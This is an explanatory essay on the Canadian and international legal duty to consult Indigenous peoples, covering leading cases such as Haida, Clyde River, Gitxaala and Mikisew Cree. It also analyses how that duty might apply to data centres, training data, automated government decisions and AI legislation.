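# Legal Duties to Consult Indigenous Peoples and the Governance of AI

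## Consultation, consent and the ways AI affects a people

The duty to consult is a government's legal obligation to consult an Indigenous people before a decision that may harm its claimed or established rights. Canadian courts have defined the duty in detail, mostly in disputes over logging, mines and pipelines, and an international treaty places a similar duty on two dozen states. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), a more demanding standard, is agreement that a people gives without coercion, before the act, and with adequate information. Nobody drafted these rules with artificial intelligence in mind, but AI can affect rights that Indigenous peoples already hold. This can happen when AI systems use land, electricity and data, when governments use AI to make decisions about people, and as legislatures begin to regulate it.

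"A people" here means a collective with its own institutions, not just a number of individuals. The United Nations has never adopted an official definition of an Indigenous people, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *International and Regional Consultation* (2024). Treaty law starts with whether a people identifies itself as Indigenous and also considers objective criteria, such as descent from those who lived in a place at the time of conquest or colonisation. Canada's constitution names the "Indian, Inuit and Metis peoples", though the usual term for the first group is now First Nations.

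### Why states owe these peoples more than the public

Under ordinary administrative law, a Canadian province that wants to license logging must deal fairly with any individual whose rights or interests its decision affects, and it is accountable to voters. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the Crown (the federal and provincial governments, in their role as bearers of legal duties) also has a legal duty to Aboriginal peoples whose claims to land are not yet proved. British Columbia had argued that it owed no further legal duty to the Haida, a people of the Pacific coast, until they proved their claim to the forests. The judges reasoned that Canada's Aboriginal peoples "were here when Europeans came" and had never been conquered, and that the Crown had asserted sovereignty over their existing societies and taken control of land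 that those societies controlled.

*Duty to Consult with Indigenous Peoples in Canada, Where Are We Today?* (El Fakhry Tuttle, 2025) recounts that Indigenous nations in North America made treaties with one another to prevent war, and that some treaties with newcomers sought the nations' consent to settlement and the use of resources. Elsewhere the newcomers took the land by force and occupation. In the view of the Supreme Court of Canada, a treaty reconciles the sovereignty that Indigenous peoples already had with the sovereignty that the Crown assumed. Many First Nations have made treaties with the Crown, but others, notably in British Columbia, have not, which is probably one reason so much of the case law comes from that province.

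Another justification rests on injury rather than on who came first. *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples* (Barume 2025), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples, treats these rights as a remedy for a particular kind of racial discrimination and for the loss of land and culture that followed from it. By this account, "Indigenous" in Africa refers mostly to hunter-gatherers and herders whose land outsiders regarded as empty, and does not mean "first inhabitants". Some African and Asian governments object that such rights privilege certain citizens over others. Barume replies that they are ordinary human rights, restated for peoples who have not been able to enjoy them. This seems convincing for rights to culture or property, but less so for a power to refuse a mine, which neighbouring communities do not have. That power probably has to be justified by prior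 self-government.

### Rights-holders and stakeholders

Officials and lawyers call a people or person with a legal right at stake a rights-holder, and one with only an interest a stakeholder. If a mine is proposed, the hotel owner down the valley, the hikers and the future miners are stakeholders, and a sensible government will hear them. But a First Nation whose hunting right the mine would damage is a rights-holder and can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government decision was lawful. The right normally belongs to the community. *The Duty to Consult Indigenous Peoples* (Brideau, 2019) explains that individual members are generally not entitled to a consultation of their own.

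Conservationists distinguish rights-holders from stakeholders in much the same way. The consultancy Equilibrium Research quotes a definition from the International Union for Conservation of Nature under which rights-holders have "legal or customary rights" to land, water and natural resources, while stakeholders have interests and concerns but not necessarily a recognised entitlement. The word "customary" matters because a people's oldest rights may not appear in any state register.

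Under the plain definition, a mining company with a valid licence is also a rights-holder, but its right comes from the state. An Indigenous people's right is older and, in Barume's account, does not depend on the state's recognition. This is also why he objects to merging "Indigenous Peoples and local communities" into one category, a common practice in climate and conservation work. Local communities have weaker rights, which a government can often override. Cameroon's human rights institution told him of a community forest scheme that put both groups under one regime; the local communities dominated its management, and the Indigenous peoples did not benefit.

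Some people avoid "stakeholder" in this setting for another reason. According to the Government of Canada's *Rethinking the word "stakeholder"* (2026), a post on an official language blog, the word recalls the wooden stakes that settlers used to claim plots before any treaty. That is a good reason for tact, but the legal distinction does not depend on it.

### From notice to consent

A government can involve a people in a decision to very different degrees. The Supreme Court of Canada describes these as a "spectrum" and warns against treating its parts as strictly separate categories. Under the court's *Haida* judgment, the degree of involvement required depends on the strength of the people's claim and the seriousness of the possible harm.

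Notice is the lowest level of consultation. If a ministry wants to replace a small bridge on a forest road where a First Nation's claim is weak and the work would disturb little, for example, it writes to the nation, shares the plans and discusses any concerns the nation raises before building.

Consultation in the fuller sense means listening before the plan is final, with a real willingness to change it. The Court took this description from a guide that New Zealand's Ministry of Justice published in 1997 on consulting Māori. In one example of failure, a court ruled that British Columbia had not properly consulted a First Nation before making a determination about an undeveloped gold mine (Chiang, 2026, *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation*). The nation said that this determination had "effectively greenlit" the project, in which case later talks could have changed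 little.

Accommodation means changing a decision, or adding conditions to it, to reduce the harm that consultation has revealed. Brideau mentions changes to a project's scope, location or timing. For example, builders might route a road around a burial ground or wait until the hunting season is over. Strictly speaking, accommodation is a possible result of consultation rather than a separate procedure. The Crown may also weigh the people's concerns against other interests in society.

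Consent is the top rung of the ladder, and the step up to it is the largest because it lets a people refuse. On every other rung the government makes the final decision. The *Haida* judges said explicitly that the Crown has no duty to reach agreement, and that a people has no veto while its claim remains unproven. Under a provincial statute, British Columbia and the Simpcw First Nation signed an agreement on 15 July 2026 that makes the nation's consent a requirement for a copper mine, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026). The constitution requires consent less often, and not absolutely. The Crown may need it to use land to which a people has established title, but Brideau notes that a government without it can still try to prove that its infringement is justified.

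### Which rules bind

Section 35 of Canada's *Constitution Act, 1982* recognises and affirms "existing aboriginal and treaty rights". El Fakhry Tuttle points out that before 1982, Parliament could amend or extinguish these rights by statute. In *R. v. Van der Peet* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada explained section 35 as a way to recognise that distinctive societies already occupied the land, and to reconcile that fact with the Crown's sovereignty. Canadian courts derive the duty to consult, which section 35 does not mention, from the honour of the Crown, the principle that the Crown must deal honourably with Indigenous peoples. No legislature can remove this duty.

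The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is the main source of the FPIC standard. States do not sign or ratify a declaration, so on the usual view it does not bind them unless they write it into their own law. Barume argues that the rights in UNDRIP already bind states because they restate human rights that treaties guarantee. The Environmental Law Institute notes that commentators also disagree about whether the Declaration affirms existing customary international law, meaning rules that bind states through general practice.

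Canada passed an Act in 2021 to implement the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and its courts are still working out the legal effect. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Act had made the Declaration part of Canada's positive law (the law in force), according to the law firm BLG (2026). In October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the approval of a nuclear waste site in Ontario, ruling that the Declaration does not automatically prevail over Canadian law that conflicts with it, according to *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (Mach, 2026).

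British Columbia has its own Act, and in December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal ruled that it gives the Declaration immediate legal effect (Narcity, *Supreme Court of Canada to decide whether to hear B.C. appeal*). The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear the province's appeal (Bennett Jones, *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes*, 2026). The Act may not last, whatever the Supreme Court decides. A late October news digest from First Peoples Law (2026) includes a call by First Nations leaders for the province's newly elected Conservatives to keep it.

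ILO Convention 169, a 1989 treaty of the International Labour Organization, binds only the states that ratify it. The Netherlands Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* lists 24 parties as of June 2026. Fourteen are in Latin America; Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand are not parties. The ILO's *Convention (No. 169) concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989) requires governments to consult in good faith "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent", but it does not require them to reach either. The treaty calls for consent before a government moves a people off its land, but a government that cannot obtain consent may still go ahead after following procedures laid down in national law.

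Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about their members, lands and knowledge. Its best-known statements are OCAP and CARE. OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) is the set of First Nations principles for information governance in Canada, and CARE (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) is a set of international principles from 2019. Neither is law in itself, but they become binding when a contract, a research ethics policy or a statute adopts them.

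### Four ways AI reaches a people

Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models, are the most tangible of the four. A large one takes up land, can draw as much electricity as a city, and often needs water to cool its machines. Some of the harm may occur far from the building, on a river that a utility dams for power or along the route of a new transmission line. Developers usually need permits, licences or project approvals for such work. These are the government acts that typically trigger the duty to consult, so a court may treat a data centre much like a mine.

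Duties to consult are harder to apply to training data. A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web, and adjusting the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Other models learn from sound or images in similar ways. The collection may contain genealogies, a visiting linguist's recordings of elders, or stories that a people tells only in certain seasons and to certain listeners. The people then loses control over who learns these things and on what terms, and nobody can simply delete a story from the model after training. The linguist may well own any copyright. A private company, perhaps in another country, usually does the copying, so there may be no government decision to consult about.

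Governments also use software to make or guide decisions about members of a people, such as which families a child-protection worker should visit, whose benefit claims need closer review, and who should get bail. If officials watched Indigenous families more closely than others in the past, their files will record more problems in those families, and a model trained on the files can repeat the pattern. The harm falls on individuals, although the duty to consult is owed to the community.

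It can also be difficult to identify the decision that requires consultation. British Columbia's online mineral registry has this problem, though it is far simpler than modern AI. The system automatically let miners register claims on Crown land without prior consultation with the First Nations affected. The Gitxaała and Ehattesaht nations challenged it in 2023, and their case is now before the Supreme Court. No official reviews a claim when a miner registers it online, so any decision to consult about must be the decision to set up the system and keep running it that way. The same would be true of a model that approves or refuses benefits.

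The last way AI can affect a people is through the laws that regulate it. A legislature may decide whether a company needs permission to train a model on other people's work, or whether communities, and not only individuals, can complain of a harm. A statute that protects only personal data, for example, would not protect a song that belongs to a clan. The effects of such a law on Indigenous peoples are easy to miss because it does not single out any people or affect their land. Convention 169 and the UN Declaration both cover legislative measures, but Canadian courts treat making statutes differently from granting permits.

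### Transformative AI and the wider question

All of this concerns existing AI. Transformative AI is AI that could change economies and societies as much as the industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution moved millions of people from farms to factories and changed how nearly everyone lived, and no one sought their agreement beforehand. If AI could do something similar, it is reasonable to ask whose agreement would make the change legitimate and how to get it.

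The law of consultation would be hard to apply to transformative AI, though it is an attractive model because courts have spent decades working out what a powerful actor owes, before it acts, to those its plans may harm. That law relies on a known people, with representatives who can speak for it and a history that explains why its answer counts for more than a neighbour's. It also relies on a bounded project, such as a mine, which has a map, a permit and a date before which someone can still call it off. Transformative AI would affect everyone, and most people belong to no body that could answer for them. Its developers cannot say in advance what all its effects will be. They are also mostly companies, and in Canada companies owe no duty to consult.

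Some of the rules made for consulting a known people about a bounded project might carry over to a technology that affects everyone, even if the whole set does not. The forest scheme in Cameroon illustrates a risk of trying to extend them. Once everyone counts as a rights-holder, the peoples with the strongest existing claim to be consulted could end up with less of a say than they have now.

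## When the Canadian duty arises and how much it demands

Canadian judges deciding a dispute over consultation first ask whether the Crown owed a duty and, if it did, how deep the consultation had to go. They then examine what officials did and, if it fell short, decide what to order. The leading cases concern timber, fish, whales and pipelines, so applying them to AI takes some inference. But in 2023 a trial judge in British Columbia applied them to the province's online mineral registry, which is software.

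### What triggers the duty

*Haida Nation* arose from a licence that British Columbia gave a forestry company in 1961 to cut trees on part of Haida Gwaii, the Pacific islands that the Haida have claimed for more than a century. The province's ministers replaced the licence three times, and in 1999 they approved its transfer to another company, Weyerhaeuser. The Haida had been objecting since at least 1994. According to the Supreme Court of Canada (2004), the minister refused to consult them because he thought that no law required it and that he had a statutory duty to replace the licence anyway.

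The judges held that the duty arises when the Crown knows, or ought to know, that an Aboriginal right or title may exist, and contemplates conduct that might harm it. Lawyers call this the *Haida* test and divide it into knowledge, conduct and potential harm.

The knowledge requirement is usually easy to meet. A credible claim is enough, because proving one can take decades, and a people that won its case might by then find its land "changed and denuded". A people gives the Crown actual knowledge by filing a claim in court or raising it in negotiations. The Crown is also treated as knowing if officials should have suspected that a people traditionally occupied the land.

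The conduct that triggers the duty includes strategic decisions as well as permits. British Columbia argued that it consulted the Haida before it issued each cutting permit, and that the licence itself did not authorize any cutting. The Supreme Court of Canada held that consulting at the permit stage was too late. Planning under the licence determined how much timber the company could cut each year, and the permits followed from that figure, so talks about a single permit could do little to change it. This may be the most useful part of the doctrine for AI, since many important choices come early, when a ministry settles what a system is for and which decisions it may make without a person.

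The claimants in *Rio Tinto Alcan v. Carrier Sekani Tribal Council* (2010) lost because they did not meet the requirement of potential harm. In the 1950s the aluminium company Alcan dammed the Nechako River in central British Columbia to generate power, and nobody consulted the First Nations that fished there. In 2007 the province's electricity utility agreed to buy Alcan's surplus power. The nations argued that the new contract required consultation on the whole project. But a regulator had found that the contract would change neither the water levels nor the management of the reservoir, and the Supreme Court agreed that no duty to consult arose.

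Under *Rio Tinto*, a people has to show a causal link between the decision the Crown now proposes and an appreciable effect on its ability to exercise a right. Speculative effects and a weaker bargaining position are not enough. Past wrongs, including an earlier failure to consult, do not trigger the duty, although a people can sue over them separately. The harm need not be physical. The judges accepted that a contract which moves control of a resource from the Crown to a private company can be harmful in itself, because it leaves the Crown less able to protect the people's interests later.

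### How deep the consultation must go

Officials have to place a case on the spectrum before any trial, by weighing the claim and the likely harm on whatever evidence there is. The first judge in the Haida case thought it reasonably probable that the Haida would prove title to at least some of the land, and substantially probable that they would prove a right to harvest old-growth red cedar. The harm was also serious, because old cedar was scarce and the licence covered almost a quarter of the islands. The province had not consulted the Haida at all on the licence itself, and the Supreme Court of Canada concluded that it had owed them something "significantly deeper than mere consultation" and might well have owed them significant accommodation.

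The judges gave no formula, and they described the low end of the scale more broadly than the high end. Notice and discussion may be enough if the claim is weak, the right is limited, *or* the possible infringement is minor. Deep consultation is for cases that combine a strong claim, a right of great importance to the people, *and* a high risk of damage that money cannot repair. On a literal reading, one weak factor can reduce the consultation required even when the other two are strong. Officials therefore have a reason to argue that the harm is slight, because if they can show this, a people with an excellent claim may get little more than a letter and a meeting.

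When deep consultation is required, a people may be entitled to make submissions, take a formal part in the decision, and receive written reasons showing how its concerns affected the result. The level of consultation required can change during the process as new facts emerge, for example if a survey finds graves on the route of a road.

The duty to consult does not guarantee agreement. Claimants must not obstruct reasonable efforts to consult them or take unreasonable positions to block a decision, although the Supreme Court of Canada allows them to bargain hard. The Crown must make reasonable efforts, but they need not be perfect. In *Coldwater First Nation v. Canada* (2020), the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the federal cabinet's second approval of the Trans Mountain expansion, an oil pipeline to the Pacific coast that several First Nations still opposed. The court reasoned that too strict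 a standard would in practice give objectors a veto. By then officials could look up what the courts expected of them in the case law, which the court described as "replete with indicia" of meaningful consultation (quoted in Wright, 2023, *British Columbia Free Entry Mining System Triggers Duty to Consult*).

The arrangement is weak when a people objects to a project itself and not to its details. Better consultation can move a pipeline or add conditions to it. Under the doctrine, a people that wants no pipeline at all gets a fair hearing, but the pipeline may well be built anyway.

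### Companies and regulators

The Supreme Court of Canada held that the logging company Weyerhaeuser did not owe the Haida a duty to consult, reversing British Columbia's Court of Appeal on that point. The duty comes from the Crown's assertion of sovereignty, so it does not fall on companies. The Crown may delegate procedural steps, such as holding meetings and gathering comments, to a company, but it remains legally responsible for the result. Companies can still be liable if they are negligent, break a contract with an Indigenous people or deal dishonestly with one.

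One of the appeal judges had worried that the Haida would have no effective remedy if only the Crown owed the duty. The Supreme Court replied that the government had plenty of power over Weyerhaeuser. It could vary permits, require changes to the management plan, or legislate, as it did in 2003 when it took back 20 percent of licensees' harvesting rights. This answer is good for forestry, where a company can do little without the government's permission, but much weaker for a software developer who needs no licence to train a model and so has no permit the government could vary.

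A regulator's decision, unlike a company's, can trigger the duty. Canada's National Energy Board operated independently of ministers and at the time had the final say on many pipelines and offshore surveys. In *Clyde River v. Petroleum Geo-Services*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2017) held that an agency exercising executive power under a statute acts on the Crown's behalf, so the board's approval of a project was Crown conduct. The Court rejected the Federal Court of Appeal's view that only a minister, a department or a Crown corporation could trigger the duty.

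The board's hearings could also fulfil the Crown's duty, fully or partly, if the board's statutory powers allowed consultation of the necessary depth. The Crown should make clear to an Indigenous people that it is relying on the regulator's process, and it must fill any gaps that process leaves. Without this rule, a government could escape the duty by handing decisions to an independent agency. The same reasoning would presumably apply to an AI regulator with power to approve or refuse systems.

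### One failure and one success

Clyde River is a mostly Inuit hamlet on Baffin Island, in the Arctic. Its people hunt whales, seals and polar bears, and a 1993 treaty protects their right to harvest marine mammals. In 2011 three companies asked the National Energy Board for permission to look for oil and gas by towing airguns through nearby waters from July to November each year for five years. Everyone involved accepted that the blasts could affect the hunt.

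During the consultation, the companies' representatives could not answer many of the residents' questions. When a resident at one public meeting asked which animals the survey would affect, they replied that this was very difficult to answer because "we're not the core experts". This happened so often that the board suspended its assessment in May 2013. Three months later the companies filed a 3,926-page document that was supposed to answer the questions. Most of it was not translated into Inuktitut, the language of the Inuit there, and nobody checked whether the communities could read it. The board resumed its work and approved the survey in June 2014.

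The Federal Court of Appeal found this sufficient, but the Supreme Court of Canada quashed the approval. The board had asked whether the survey was likely to cause significant environmental harm. According to Law Times' *National Energy Board process not fulfilling Crown duty to conduct deep consultation*, a digest of the case, the board did not consider the treaty that was the source of the hunting right or how the survey would affect that right. Nunatsiaq News' *Clyde River scores big win for Nunavut Inuit at the Supreme Court* (2017) quotes the judges' finding that there were no oral hearings and no funding for participation. The judges said these safeguards are not always necessary, but their absence here had "significantly impaired the quality of consultation". The Inuit had also not been told that the board's process was meant to be the Crown's consultation.

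On the same day, the judges ruled against the Chippewas of the Thames, a First Nation in southern Ontario that claimed title, harvesting rights and treaty rights in the area. Enbridge wanted to alter a pipeline that crosses the nation's traditional territory, partly to increase the pipeline's flow, according to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Chippewas of the Thames First Nation v. Enbridge Pipelines Inc*. This time the board had funded the First Nation, which had filed evidence and made oral argument. The circumstances made it sufficiently clear that the Crown was relying on this process, according to Law Times' *Crown may rely on steps taken by administrative body*. The board assessed the possible effects on Indigenous rights, found the risks minimal, attached conditions to address them and gave written reasons. The judges called the result "manifestly adequate".

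The two cases differed in what was at stake as well as in procedure. The Inuit had an established treaty right, and the survey would have sent sound through the waters off their coast for five summers. The Ontario project changed an existing pipeline. Holding a hearing, funding the participants, translating the documents and writing reasons all probably help, but a regulator that copied the Ontario procedure for a project with effects like the survey's might still lose in court.

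### What courts order

If officials misjudged the seriousness of the claim or of the harm, a reviewing court will usually correct them. If they judged both correctly, the court will intervene only if their process was unreasonable. The Supreme Court of Canada has said that the focus is on the process of consultation and accommodation, not the outcome.

Courts usually remedy inadequate consultation by quashing the decision, as in Clyde River. The company can then apply again, and the Crown can approve the project again after consulting properly, which is roughly what happened with Trans Mountain. Courts can also grant an injunction that stops the activity, award damages, or order the Crown to consult before proceeding. The Supreme Court of Canada considers all of these a poor substitute for consulting in time, and the Inuit of Clyde River waited three years after the approval for their ruling.

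### Gitxaała and the automatic registry

The closest precedent for an automated government decision is *Gitxaala v. British Columbia (Chief Gold Commissioner)* (2023), in which the Gitxaała and Ehattesaht nations challenged the province's mineral registry. Justice Ross decided the case in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, which is a trial court.

The mining system dates from 1859, when prospectors marked their claims with stakes. In 2004 the province replaced the stakes with a website. Any adult resident could buy a miner's certificate for $25, open an online map of the province, click on an available cell of about 20 hectares and pay $1.75 per hectare, or about $35 for the cell. The claim took effect on payment. The holder could then enter the land, dig pits and trenches with hand tools and remove a limited amount of ore. Wright puts the number of new claims at 5,000 to 6,000 a year.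 The province consulted First Nations only later, for example when a miner wanted to bring in machinery.

By the hearing, the province accepted that it knew of the two nations' claims and that there was Crown conduct to examine. It argued that the digging it allowed was "nil or negligible" and so did too little harm to trigger the duty. It also said it had no discretion to consult because registration was automatic.

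Justice Ross's answer on automation has the widest application beyond mining. He said registration was automatic only because the Chief Gold Commissioner, who ran the registry, had designed it that way. The mining statute let the commissioner set requirements for registration and close areas to new mining claims. The software was further evidence of this discretion, because it already told each miner which First Nations had claims to the land, though nothing in the statute required this. It sent no notice to the First Nations. The judge inferred that, until at least 2021, the commissioner's office thought it more important to tell miners about Indigenous groups than to tell Indigenous groups about miners.

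Justice Ross accepted the nations' evidence about harm to cultural and spiritual places. The Ehattesaht value the crystals in their territory, and a company had staked a claim there and begun removing them. The Gitxaała have gathered coloured chalk for paint at Ksgaxlam for centuries, and they believe supernatural beings, the naxnanox, live in dens whose locations the Gitxaała keep secret. Justice Ross asked how Catholics would feel about a mineral claim at the shrine of Lourdes, or Jews about one at the Western Wall. He held that a court must look at harm from the First Nation's perspective, not the province's, and that damage to such a place could be permanent.

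The judge also found several economic and physical harms. Ore that a miner had removed would be gone even if the mineral claim later lapsed. Registering a claim gave the holder part of what the nations said was theirs, along with an exclusive right to explore, which a company could use to raise money from investors. The nations lost that opportunity. The pits and trenches also did more than negligible harm to the people whose land it was, especially where one company held many adjacent cells. Because these harms followed from the way the mining law operated, he applied this part of his ruling to the whole province. His finding on sacred places, by contrast, rested on the two nations' own evidence.

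Justice Ross rejected one of the Gitxaała's arguments, that the registry undermined their own legal order, the *ayaawx*, by authorising strangers to do what Gitxaała law forbids. He held that the *Haida* test does not cover this kind of harm. While title is unproven, the Crown's job is to look after the land so that the nation can govern it later. Conduct therefore triggers the duty only if it would impede that future government, and the nations had complained only about interference with governing now. He added that everything the province does in a claimed territory rests on provincial and not Indigenous law, so the argument would require consultation on all of it.

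The last step is not entirely convincing, because a brief notice might be enough to satisfy a duty over a trivial matter. In an earlier case about moose hunting, another judge of the same court treated hunting without a hereditary chief's permission as a serious affront to the law of the Gitanyow people, and required deeper consultation partly for that reason. Justice Ross distinguished that case because the province had already consulted about the moose harvest and the only dispute was over the depth of consultation. The two rulings may be consistent if harm to a people's legal order can deepen a duty that something else has triggered, but cannot trigger one alone.

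The remedy was cautious. The judge declared that the commissioner had breached the Crown's obligations by setting up automatic registration with no system for consultation, but he suspended the declaration for 18 months, until late March 2025, to give the province time to design one. He refused an injunction against new claims, partly because it might give the nations more than the accommodation they would eventually get through consultation. He also refused to cancel the existing claims. He reasoned that the duty is forward-looking and that miners had relied in good faith on a system everyone presumed valid.

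He also did not say how much consultation a new claim requires. Wright points out that this leaves the content of the duty open, and that other provinces and territories with similar mining systems may fare worse. British Columbia's statute survived because it gave the commissioner enough discretion to consult. A statute that compelled officials to register every claim might be unconstitutional. The province's Court of Appeal ruled in December 2025 on a different part of the judgment, which concerned the UN Declaration.

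### Does section 35 protect data?

All the rights in these cases attach to land, harvesting or cultural practice. Data does not obviously belong with these, so any argument for including it has to rely on analogy, and the analogy is stronger for some data than for others.

The argument for a duty to consult is strongest for knowledge whose secrecy is itself a custom. Canadian courts recognise an Aboriginal right where a practice, custom or tradition was integral to a people's distinctive culture before contact with Europeans. Rules about who may learn a story or visit a place could well qualify. Suppose a ministry had obtained a map of the Gitxaała dens in an earlier consultation, and proposed to put it in a public dataset or use it to train a model that answers questions about land. The disclosure might be as irreversible as digging a trench, even though nobody would disturb the ground,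 and irreversibility was central to Justice Ross's finding on sacred places. The people concerned would therefore have a respectable argument that the ministry must consult them first. An awkward feature of the duty is that a people often has to reveal sensitive knowledge to officials in order to protect it.

The duty is harder to establish for ordinary administrative records. A First Nation may argue that, as a self-governing people, it should control information about itself, including its members' health, school or benefit files. That is a claim about governance, and the reasoning in *Gitxaala* suggests that overriding a nation's present system of government does not trigger the duty. That case concerned unproven claims to land, however, so a court might distinguish it. A nation would have a far stronger case if a treaty gave it power over its own records, because it could then rely on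 an established right.

### The test applied to three AI decisions

The examples that follow are hypothetical, and the conclusions are analysis, not settled law.

**An automated permit system would probably trigger the duty.** Suppose British Columbia lets an AI model approve small works on Crown land, such as forest roads and test drilling, without an official reading each application. The ministry knows which First Nations claim the land, its decision to install the system is Crown conduct, and an approval in the wrong place could permanently destroy a site. After *Gitxaala*, the ministry could not say that the software left it nothing to consult about. It would have to consult before launch on matters such as where the model may never approve anything, what counts as minor work, and which applications must go to a person.

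That would not satisfy the duty for every later permit. Some applications would require deep consultation, which a model could not carry out alone. Even the lightest consultation takes more than software sending a notice and a map, because the Crown has to discuss any concerns the people raises. Deep consultation may also require written reasons that show how those concerns affected the decision, and the plausible reasons a model generates may not be what determined its output. The Supreme Court of Canada also quoted an earlier warning that governments may not leave decisions that risk infringing Aboriginal rights to "an unstructured discretionary administrative regime" without explicit guidance. Using a model whose criteria nobody can state might violate that limit.

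Developers often retrain and adjust models, and consulting on every change would be unreasonable. *Rio Tinto* suggests a workable test, under which only a change that might cause new harm would trigger a fresh duty. Raising the size of project that the model may approve would probably meet that test, but a security patch would not. A retrained model that scores better overall but has become more lenient about projects in one valley would fall between these cases, and the ministry might not notice the shift unless it tested for it.

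It is doubtful that a child-welfare risk score would trigger the duty to consult. Suppose a provincial ministry adopts a model that ranks reports of neglect, so that social workers visit the families with the highest scores first. The ministry is the Crown, and choosing the model is a strategic decision of the kind *Haida Nation* covers. The score only advises social workers, but that should not matter much if in practice it determines whom they visit.

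The difficult part is identifying a right that could be affected. A First Nation would have to claim something like a collective right to raise its children in its own culture, or to govern its own child services, because unfair treatment of individual parents would not be enough. A 2019 Act of Parliament states that the self-government right in section 35 includes authority over child and family services. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2024 without deciding whether section 35 includes that authority. A nation whose treaty gives it power to make laws on child services, as the Nisga'a treaty does, has a stronger claim.

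Causation would be contested too. Past over-surveillance may have filled the files with reports about Indigenous families, but under *Rio Tinto* a past wrong does not trigger the duty. The nation would need evidence that the new score may make things worse, for instance if it results in more investigators being sent to its families than social workers would send on their own. A ministry that had never tested the model on Indigenous families would be best placed to produce this evidence but would have the least reason to do so. If a court did find a duty, it would probably require fairly deep consultation, because money cannot make up for a childhood spent away from one's people.

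The terms of purchase might also support an argument that the duty arises. If the ministry bought the score from a company under a contract that barred officials from inspecting or changing it, a nation could compare this to the transfer of control that *Rio Tinto* recognised as harmful. The comparison is imperfect because that passage concerned control over a resource, but the worry in both cases is that the Crown can no longer do anything by the time the nation objects.

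**A national computing subsidy would probably not trigger the duty.** If the federal government spent billions on cheap access to AI chips for universities and start-ups, it would be hard to name the right at stake or who holds it. The money might eventually help someone build a model that harms a First Nation, but a court would very likely call that speculative. The *Haida* test requires a link to a particular right, so a diffuse effect on everyone would not meet it, even if the programme turned out to affect Indigenous peoples more than any permit ever had. If Parliament created the subsidy by statute, the separate rule for legislatures would also apply.

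The answer changes when the funding is tied to a particular site. A grant for a data centre there, with a new transmission line across land that a First Nation claims, looks much more like the Haida logging licence. Even if the grant did not authorise construction, the Crown should probably consult before signing it if it fixed the project's size and location, because later talks about building permits could then change little. Alberta's Wonder Valley, a proposed complex of AI data centres, raises this question of timing in practice. A fund that names no sites but pays only for very large facilities near cheap hydroelectric power falls between the two extremes. Officials might be able to list the few rivers that qualify and the peoples who fish there. *Rio Tinto* leaves open how short that list must be before the harm is no longer speculative.

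## Whether governments must consult before making AI law

In *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada (Governor General in Council)* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada concluded that the Crown has no duty to consult Indigenous peoples while ministers prepare a bill or Parliament debates it. British Columbia's legislature would therefore probably not have to consult a First Nation before passing a statute that lets an AI model approve forest roads on land the nation claims, though a ministry would probably have to consult the nation before making the same arrangement itself.

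### How the judges divided in *Mikisew Cree*

The Mikisew Cree are a First Nation in north-eastern Alberta. Under Treaty 8, which they joined in 1899, they gave up ownership of a large territory but kept the right to hunt, trap and fish on it. In 2012, without consulting them, the federal government introduced two bills that changed much of Canada's environmental law. The new laws would let oil companies and others build on or near many waterways without government approval. The Mikisew Cree objected that nobody would then check for harm to fish and wildlife.

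A Federal Court judge held that ministers should have given the nation notice and a chance to make submissions when they introduced the bills. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed this decision. According to the summary in Federal Courts Reports' *Canada c. Première nation crie Mikisew* (2017), the court thought such a duty would be impractical and would hamper ministers' lawmaking.

All nine Supreme Court judges agreed that the nation could not bring this case in the Federal Court, which may review only the decisions of a federal board, commission or other tribunal. Ministers working on a bill are none of these. That was enough to decide the appeal. The judges' views on the duty to consult were therefore technically obiter, as Ogden (2020), in *Williams Lake and Mikisew Cree*, points out, meaning that the result did not depend on them and they do not strictly bind later courts. Lower courts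 are still unlikely to ignore seven judges of the Supreme Court. The nine wrote four sets of reasons:

| Reasons written by | Judges in the group | Duty to consult on a bill? | Does the honour of the Crown apply to lawmaking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Karakatsanis | 3 | No | Yes |
| Justice Abella | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Justice Brown | 1 | No | No |
| Justice Rowe | 3 | No | No |

Justice Karakatsanis reasoned that courts had developed the duty to consult as a check on officials, and that its remedies suit official decisions. Judges who supervised the drafting of bills would exceed their role and might constrain an elected legislature. But she accepted that it matters little to a people whose rights are harmed which branch of the state did it. She said the Crown still had to act honourably, and courts might develop other protections, probably a declaration after the law had passed.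 Justice Brown thought this approach would make the law very uncertain. Justice Rowe objected on more practical grounds that a duty to consult could make bills and budgets very complicated to prepare, and that courts are badly placed to supervise dealings between Indigenous peoples and legislators.

Justice Abella thought whether the duty to consult applies should depend on the effect on Indigenous rights. Section 35 already limits what Parliament may do, so she found it "quite ironic that parliamentary sovereignty would now be used as a shield" (quoted in OKT Law's *Supreme Court decision in Mikisew falls short on reconciliation*). She would have let courts act only after a bill became law, and then usually by declaring that the Crown had breached its duty.

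Martin (2026), who criticizes all four opinions, argues that consultation would not have taken any power from Parliament. The duty gives nobody a veto, so Parliament could have listened to the Mikisew Cree and still passed the same laws. This seems right about sovereignty, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about courts, because a judge would have to decide whether the ministers had listened enough.

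The waterways example shows the problem with waiting until after a law is passed to consult. Before 2012, officials had to approve many of these structures, and each approval was a Crown decision that could trigger the duty. A statute that abolishes the approval also removes the occasion for consultation. An AI law could easily do the same if Parliament exempted a class of systems from licensing and review, because there might never be a later government decision to which the *Haida* test applied.

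### Challenges that remain possible

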